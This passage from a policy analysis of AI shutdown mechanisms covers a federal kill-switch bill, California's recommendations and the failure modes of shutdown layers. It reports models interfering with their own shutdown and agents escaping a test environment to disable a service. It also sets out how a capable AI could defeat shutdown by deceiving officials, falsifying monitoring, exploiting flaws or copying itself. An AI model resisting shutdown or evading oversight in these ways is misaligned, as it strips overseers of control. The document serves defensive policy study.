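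Defying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. The larger fine would far exceed the daily revenue of a company that earns $500 million a year from its model, or about $1.4 million a day. Over a year, the maximum fine would total $7.3 billion. If a company's model brings in more than that, the fine would be smaller than the revenue lost by shutting down, though few companies would want the legal and political consequences of defying the order.

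The bill might not have covered the July breach that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only incidents outside structured testing and applies to models a company offers to others. The breach began in a test, with a model OpenAI had not released. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu nevertheless presents the bill as an answer to it. The text is unclear, but a court might side with Lieu because the agents left the test environment and a released model also took part.

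The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair on November 18, wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in January.

### What the bill leaves unclear

The federal government has already stopped AI models without such a law. The June order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models came from the Commerce Department, under export control law. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarizes Alan Rozenshtein's argument in the legal publication Lawfare that the government has enormous power over leading AI models but no coherent standard for using it. Lieu's office calls the use of export law for this order awkward, and his bill would provide a more direct procedure.

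The bill says who would act, one of the points that Frazier and Lisa Klaassen found unclear in kill switch proposals. It is less clear about what a company must shut off, because it lists stopping inference and shutting down as separate actions but doesn't define shutting down. A shutdown order may or may not cover copies that a customer runs on its own machines.

The bill is also only partly clear about when an order is justified. A death toll is a clear test, but "a goal that is not a goal intended by the developer" could describe much ordinary misbehavior. However, the bill allows an order only after an incident has occurred, although some supporters describe it as letting the government act on a credible *risk* of catastrophe. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, so the government might learn of one long after the developer did.

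### California's measures

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* on September 18, 2026. It directed a state agency to recommend, by November 16, whether to require a kill switch for the most capable models, with an independent organization continually verifying that the switch works. The order did not create a kill switch or let anyone use one.

Newsom published the recommendations on November 18. They call for companies to develop verified procedures for shutting down their models and for the state to be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). That power would apply when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system itself, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026).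 Developers of large systems would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours, down from 15 days now, and demonstrate that they can shut their systems down.

Independent checks are the most useful addition, because a company that has never tested its shutdown switch may not know the switch is broken. But auditors usually depend on the companies for work. A staff member at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, told a state Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. One suggestion in the recommendations is for state officials to assign auditors instead of letting companies hire them.

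None of this is law yet. Legislators can introduce bills from December 7. *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly when he takes office in January. Congress could still limit what California does. The original version of a rival federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would have barred states from adding new duties on audits and incident reporting, but in November one of its sponsors proposed keeping state laws that give more protection.

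### Whether an order adds another way to stop

Under the federal bill, the Secretary sends an order to the developer, whose staff carry it out with the company's own controls. The government would be a second source of authority, but it would depend on the same controls as the company, so its order would fail if those controls had failed.

How much an order helps depends on why the model is still running. An order can compel a developer that refuses to stop the model for commercial reasons, and may settle an argument inside an undecided company. It doesn't help a developer that has lost its credentials or control plane. This supports Colgan and colleagues' criticism that current proposals neglect how to carry out a stop.

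This criticism is a little too harsh on the federal bill and California's recommendations. Both would require companies to have a working shutdown capability before an emergency, and would have someone check it. That could make the software layer more reliable, which matters because people will try that layer first. Anthropic also withdrew the models on the day the June order arrived, which shows that a cooperative company can act quickly.

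But neither measure would create a mechanism that works when the developer can't act. The clause proposed in the House of Lords comes closer, because it would also let a minister give orders to data center operators. It would still depend on the shared steps, since officials would need to hear about the incident and most of the evidence would come from the developer's own monitoring.

### Why people hesitate

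Stopping a valuable AI system immediately harms identifiable people, including customers, colleagues and shareholders. The benefit is avoiding a disaster that might never have happened anyway. Second Thoughts compares this with NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 despite warnings about the cold. If managers had delayed the launch, they would have had no explosion to show that the delay was justified.

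Delay also tends to look reasonable at each step. In 2022, NASA left its Artemis I rocket on the launch pad as a storm approached, because moving it indoors would have set back the schedule. Managers kept waiting for a better forecast until it was too late to move it. An AI company could similarly keep waiting for one more piece of analysis until it was too late to shut down its system.

After the July incident, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. Its new monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing as the monitored models use to produce their output. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models* (Nolan, 2026), experts argued that the models' behavior may already have met the conditions under which OpenAI's own policy required a pause in development. A written rule can shorten the decision, but people still have to agree that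 the conditions apply, and the company applying the rule would also pay for the pause.

Some supporters of the federal bill think instead that being able to shut down AI systems would help developers commercially. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, expects developers who can reliably stop their agents to release products faster and win customers in riskier markets. That gives companies a stronger reason to build a switch than to use one.

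### Acting early or waiting

The case for stopping early is strongest when a stop causes little loss. Suppose a stop causes a loss *C* whether or not the alarm is real, while ignoring a real alarm causes a loss *H*. If the probability that the alarm is real is *p*, the expected loss from waiting is *pH*, so stopping is better when *p* is greater than *C*/*H*.

Suppose an alarm has a 2 percent chance of being real, and a real incident would cause $100 million in damage. Pausing a single run at a cost of $1 million is worthwhile, because it breaks even at a 1 percent chance. Shutting down every model the company runs would cost $50 million and break even only at a 50 percent chance, so it isn't justified. An operator who could only shut down everything would have to wait for much better evidence. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that a stop prevents all the harm and that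 waiting prevents none of it. But the example shows why precise, reversible stops are so useful, since they let people act while they are still unsure.

OpenAI uses this approach in one of its products. A monitor can pause an agent's session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. A mistaken pause then delays the user by a few minutes. No comparable arrangement exists for a data center, where a mistaken power cut could take days to repair.

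OpenAI's decision to resume its evaluations after the July 5 incident is the clearest recent example of acting too late. Zvi calls it an "utterly insane move" in *What Happened*. That criticism is easier to make with hindsight, since the people who decided did not know what another team had seen in May. But they did know that agents had brought down an internal service, and keeping the evaluations paused while they found out why would have done little harm compared with what followed.

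Stopping at every alarm also causes problems. If most alarms are false, staff learn to dismiss them and may pay less attention to a real one. Customers who lose service repeatedly may move to a less careful provider. And if an alarm reliably stops a system, anyone who can trigger false alarms can stop it too, which would be a serious weakness in a model that hospitals or banks depend on.

Second Thoughts suggests giving the shutdown decision to an independent group, probably in government, like the range safety officer who can destroy a rocket that veers off course. It also recommends clear criteria, rehearsals, and keeping any AI that might need to be shut down out of critical systems. A range safety officer can see plainly from tracking equipment where a rocket is heading, an advantage an AI regulator would lack. Second Thoughts acknowledges that unambiguous criteria for AI will be hard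 to write.

Its main example can also be read differently. OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, then reinstated him within days under overwhelming pressure from staff and investors. The essay presents this as a warning that people who shut down an AI will have to turn it back on. A reader replied that the board lost support only when it became clear that it had no convincing reason for firing him, and that switching off an AI would work if there were one. If the reader is right, whoever orders a shutdown needs evidence that others will accept, and the AI can use the time spent gathering it.

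## How a more capable AI affects each layer

A stuck latch or an overloaded control plane can make a shutdown fail no matter how capable the AI is. Other failures become more likely as the AI improves, sometimes at several layers at once. The abilities that matter most are finding software flaws, persuading or deceiving people, running copies elsewhere, and doing the work of operators.

### Which layers each ability affects

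An AI that can find software flaws mainly threatens the software and firmware layers. In *AI security policy*, the security engineer Eric Rescorla (ekr, 2026) describes current models as very effective at finding and exploiting such flaws. This skill might also help an AI interfere with a building-management system or a utility's control room.

Persuasion and deception can affect every layer, because people decide whether to use each one. How much they matter depends on how many people have to agree. Suppose an AI has a 5 percent chance of talking any one person out of a shutdown. If five people must all approve the shutdown, the AI only has to dissuade one of them, and its chance of success is about 23 percent. If any of the five can order it alone, the AI has to dissuade them all, and its chance is about one in three million.

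A compelled grid cut is closer to the first arrangement, since officials, probably a court, and a utility all have to act. Both figures assume that the five people judge independently, but they may all be wrong together if they rely on the same falsified monitoring.

Running copies of the AI elsewhere reduces how much of it each switch can stop, without damaging any switch. An AI that does operators' work, such as maintaining servers, has legitimate access to the equipment, and staff get less practice running it themselves.

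The table lists what each ability puts at risk or out of reach:

| Ability | Software | Firmware and chips | Facility | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding software flaws | Control plane and login service | Management controllers and licensing computers | Networked controls, but not a breaker that staff open by hand | The utility's networked controls, but not a crew at the substation |
| Persuading or deceiving people | Engineers who can end the jobs | Server staff, or the authority that issues licenses | Data center staff | Officials, judges and utility staff |
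| Running copies elsewhere | Copies in clusters the operator doesn't control | Copies on chips without the mechanism | Copies in other buildings | Copies at other sites |
| Doing operators' work | Systems that agents maintain | Servers that agents manage remotely | Cooling or power equipment that AI runs | Grid operations that rely on AI |

Experiments have found early forms of several of these abilities. In 2025, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research found that some models interfered with a mechanism that was about to shut them down before they had finished their tasks. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. In the full study, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some properties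 that make models possible to monitor are weakening faster than they had expected.

AISI has also tested whether models can copy themselves. Success rates in simplified tests rose from about 5 percent in 2023 to about 60 percent in 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, although the institute thought a real attempt would probably fail. Those tests measure ability, because the researchers tell the model what to do. The shutdown experiments come closer to measuring inclination, but the setting was artificial, and the models had an unfinished task and no evident plan to escape human control.

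### Failures that an AI could arrange

The table below lists the four reasons the Brown University paper gives for why the steps before a grid cut might fail. If these failures were unrelated, all four would rarely happen in the same emergency.

Colgan and colleagues argue that a capable AI could cause all four failures. It could persuade, deceive or coerce the people who would order a shutdown, compromise the computer systems that would carry it out, or falsify its own monitoring so that nobody noticed a problem. They conclude that four failures at once would be "the situation an adversarial system would try to arrange" rather than bad luck.

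This argument requires an AI that has both the ability to do these things and an aim that a shutdown would frustrate. The aim need not be hostile to people, since an agent might resist a shutdown only because it would leave a task unfinished. But most of the four failures can also happen when the AI has no such aim:

| Failure | How it could happen without any aim | What an adversarial AI could add |
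|---|---|---|
| The developer is unwilling | Stopping would cost too much or create legal risks | Persuasion or threats |
| The developer is unable | Another firm controls the hardware, or an outage blocks the control plane | Interference with the systems that carry out the order |
| Credentials and monitoring work against the developer | A human intruder takes them over; an ordinary fault can blind the monitoring but not turn it against anyone | False records and misuse of its own access |
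| Nobody agrees in time | Teams don't share what they know, as in July 2026 | Reasons to doubt the evidence |

Only the third failure requires a deliberate act, and a person could be responsible for it. In the Brown paper's scenario, an ordinary license agreement prevents the original developer from stopping the agent.

An adversarial AI matters mainly because it could make the failures coincide. Suppose each failure happens by accident in 10 percent of emergencies, independently of the others, so that all four coincide once in 10,000. Suppose also that in one emergency in 100, an AI tries to cause all four and succeeds half the time. The chance that all four occur is then approximately:

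*p*<sup>4</sup> + *as* = 0.1<sup>4</sup> + (0.01 × 0.5) = 0.0051

Here *p* is the chance of each accidental failure, *a* is the share of emergencies that involve such an AI, and *s* is its success rate. If such AIs were involved in 1 percent of emergencies, they would cause about 50 joint failures for every accidental one. Accidents would be the more common cause only if such AIs were involved in fewer than one emergency in 5,000.

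That result depends on the accidental failures being independent. If they cluster in hard incidents, as in the earlier example where all four layers failed together 4.5 percent of the time, accidental joint failures would outnumber deliberate ones by about nine to one. The Brown argument is therefore right that multiplying the layers' failure rates is invalid against a capable adversary, but it doesn't show that adversaries would cause most joint failures. Nobody has published a sound estimate of *a* or *s*.

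Recent incidents don't settle the matter either. Experts quoted in Northeastern University's *AI has been stepping out of bounds. Should you be worried?* blame human oversight and misunderstood instructions more than any rebellion by AI, which fits the ordinary explanations in the table. But they could comment only on incidents that people had discovered, which would exclude any that an AI had successfully concealed.

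The right response depends on whether the loss of control is accidental or the AI is adversarial. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) recommends automatic "circuit breakers" for accidental loss of control. These would act quickly and be easy to reset, like the rules that halt stock trading during a crash. For an adversarial AI, the paper recommends that authorities take increasingly severe measures and keep each in place until they have verified that the threat is over.

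Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the paper doesn't explain how to distinguish adversarial behavior by an AI from an ordinary fault. An adversarial AI would have good reason to make its behavior look like a fault. If it succeeded, staff might reset the circuit breaker and let it continue.

### Dependence without hostility

Several shutdown layers can also come to depend on the same AI without anyone intending it. According to an October securities filing reported in Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic's model Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September 2026, and each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Engineers who tried to read all of that code in the same number of hours would have about one forty-fifth as much time for each line.

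The company had reported only an eightfold increase over 2024 for the second quarter, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, which cautions that the real productivity gain is unclear. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, and neither shows how much AI-written code is in the programs that a shutdown would use.

If Claude wrote much of a control plane, its monitoring and its login service, a mistake Claude tends to make could appear in all three. The 27 programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment worked separately and still made some of the same mistakes, and a single author would probably repeat its mistakes more often. Anthropic also uses Claude to review proposed code changes, and a reviewer based on the same model as the writer may miss the writer's mistakes.

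The same weakness could appear in more than one layer because the companies that make server firmware, building-management software and utility control systems may all use the same few AI models to write code, even though they have different owners and never share a network. This risk is an inference from the earlier software experiments. No published study measures it for AI shutdown, and no incident report links a failed shutdown to AI-written code.

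AI also does some of the work that people would have to take over after a shutdown. *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (Huamani, 2026) reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic in August 2026. Claude led 26 percent of the company's model research and development that month, up from none in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision.

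If Anthropic had to stop every copy of Claude, it would also stop agents that its engineers might use to find and repair the fault. Facebook had a similar problem in 2021, when an outage disabled the tools its engineers needed to fix it. A company can reduce this dependence by keeping staff who can make repairs without AI, or by using a different model for repairs. The staff would need regular practice, and the second model would need its own safeguards.

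Gruetzemacher counts extreme dependence of this kind as a form of accidental loss of control. People could rely on AI for so long that they lose essential skills or can no longer agree to switch it off. In that case, nobody would be willing to open a breaker, even if every breaker worked.

### AI in cooling and grid operation

In the physical layers, the best-documented uses of AI leave people or simpler control systems in charge. In 2018 Google described an AI system that controls the cooling in several of its data centers. Every five minutes, the system uses readings from thousands of sensors to choose settings that should save energy. The data center's own control system checks those settings against the operators' safety limits before applying them, and staff can return to conventional automatic control at any time.

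Google's arrangement separates decisions about energy use from the rules that protect the equipment. It also lets staff keep the building cool without the AI. If an operator had no such fallback, stopping the AI could overheat servers throughout the building, including those unrelated to the emergency.

On the grid, AI often helps with planning and paperwork. In April 2025, PJM announced that it would work with Google on AI tools for reviewing applications to connect new power plants. That July, California's grid operator announced a trial of AI software that analyzes reports of equipment outages. Neither project put AI in charge of disconnecting customers.

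Protective relays, the devices that open grid breakers automatically, respond to electrical conditions such as excessive current and work without advice from an AI model, so they limit the damage a bad recommendation could do. But they can't replace a shutdown order, because a data center running a dangerous model can draw a normal current.

The layers would become more dependent on one another if an operator let the same AI maintain the servers, manage the cooling and control the electrical equipment. One mistake could then affect all three, and stopping the AI would remove some of the controls that staff need to run the building. Google's 2018 system covers only cooling and has a separate fallback, so it isn't evidence that this has happened.

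### Copies beyond the reach of a shutdown

All four layers act on particular equipment, so a copy running elsewhere can be beyond the reach of all four. Suppose operators know where every copy is and have a 99 percent chance of stopping each one, independently of the rest. With ten copies at separate sites, they have about a 90 percent chance of stopping them all. With 100 copies, the chance falls to about 37 percent.

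Adding a second shutdown layer at each site would help stop the copies that operators know about, but not any that remain undiscovered. If the second layer worked in 90 percent of the cases where the first failed, the chance of stopping any one known copy would rise to 99.9 percent, and the chance of stopping all 100 to about 90 percent.

This problem can arise even if the AI never escapes, because developers license models to other firms and some publish the weights for anyone to download.

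Colgan and colleagues say that some agents "seem to be able to transfer rapidly to almost any device", but give no example. Such a transfer is more plausible for the small program that directs an agent than for the large model that does its reasoning, which usually needs specialized chips. If only the small program moves, stopping the servers that run its model normally stops the agent. If the model's weights have also moved, operators have to find the new hardware.

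Surviving copies also make it harder to restart safely. Gruetzemacher distinguishes *containment*, which stops an AI from operating freely, from *threat neutralization*, which removes the danger before people lift the restrictions. Easy reversal is useful after a false alarm, but if authorities restore power and networks while copies of a dangerous AI remain, they may bring it back and recreate the emergency.

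If copies spread around the world, officials might consider much more drastic measures. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, assessed three that the United States could, in theory, carry out alone and at short notice:

- **Electromagnetic pulse:** A burst of energy from a nuclear explosion high above the Earth might damage electronics, but its effect on the AI would be highly uncertain. It could also cripple essential infrastructure and provoke a nuclear war.
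- **Internet shutdown:** This could make it harder for the AI to spread or coordinate its copies, but it would probably be incomplete and would severely disrupt essential services.
- **Specialized AI:** An AI built to fight the rogue one might do less collateral damage, but the idea is speculative and people could lose control of that AI too.

Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to offer a reliable solution once a rogue AI has spread globally, so governments should plan and coordinate before a crisis and, above all, prevent a rogue AI from spreading that far. This is a good reason to stop a dangerous AI while its copies are few and easy to find. But the analysis is preliminary and doesn't assess local measures such as cutting power to data centers, so it offers little evidence of how well a local shutdown would work.

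### Defenses that don't require outsmarting the AI

Axios reports that researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. Physical disconnection depends least on software, which is the best reason to expect it to remain useful.

After the 2015 attack on Ukraine's electricity distributors, crews restored the power by hand, which is some evidence that manual control can work when an adversary has taken over the network. But those attackers were human, and the crews knew which equipment to operate. An AI might mislead staff about which breaker to open, or persuade them that they didn't need to open it.

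Gruetzemacher argues that safeguards should rely on physical and mathematical limits that even a superintelligent AI (one far more capable than people) could not overcome. For example, large power plants and grids would keep a human-controlled physical shutdown that nobody could bypass through a computer. Restarting them would require two people to prove their identities in person. Hardware in autonomous robots would stop them unless they received regular cryptographic authorization.

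These safeguards might leave an AI with only risky ways to resist, such as deceiving people. If it had to complete four steps, each with an independent 30 percent chance of exposing it, its chance of completing all four unnoticed would be 0.7<sup>4</sup>, or about 24 percent. Several layers can therefore help even against an AI that could defeat each one, as long as people who discover the attempt can still stop it.

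So far the support for this approach is theoretical. Gruetzemacher says that the proposed examples all have limitations and would need experts to work out the details. The mathematical limits are less certain than the physical ones because cryptography generally relies on problems that nobody has found a practical way to solve, and a more capable AI might find one. A disconnected server can't run, but someone still has to disconnect the right one.

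If essential infrastructure were secure enough, people would have less need to reach every copy of a dangerous AI. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, an essay discussing similar work at RAND, points out that this security could also protect against criminals, hostile governments and models whose weights are public. That would be a large advantage over shutdown, which requires finding the attacker, but hardening would require protecting a great many possible targets.

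Gruetzemacher expects strong safeguards to deter some AI systems from trying to take control, because they would be less sure of succeeding. This assumes that the AI weighs its chances and would rather wait than fail. Gruetzemacher also notes that an AI expecting its developer to replace it might take large risks anyway. No experiment shows that shutdown layers would deter a highly capable AI.

Defenders can also use a more capable AI to find flaws. Anthropic estimates that automatic review by Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. This is evidence that AI can make ordinary software more reliable, but the estimate is based on known past failures rather than a test against an AI trying to defeat a shutdown.

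Defenders have the advantage of inspecting their own systems before an emergency, but they still have to install the repairs. That can take longer than finding the flaws, especially in firmware spread across many machines. ekr judges that the balance currently favors attackers and may for some time. According to the draft, current best practice is to assume that a model will misbehave and to limit the damage it can do. An operator following that advice would keep agents away from the shutdown controls, even if the agents could maintain those controls better than people do.
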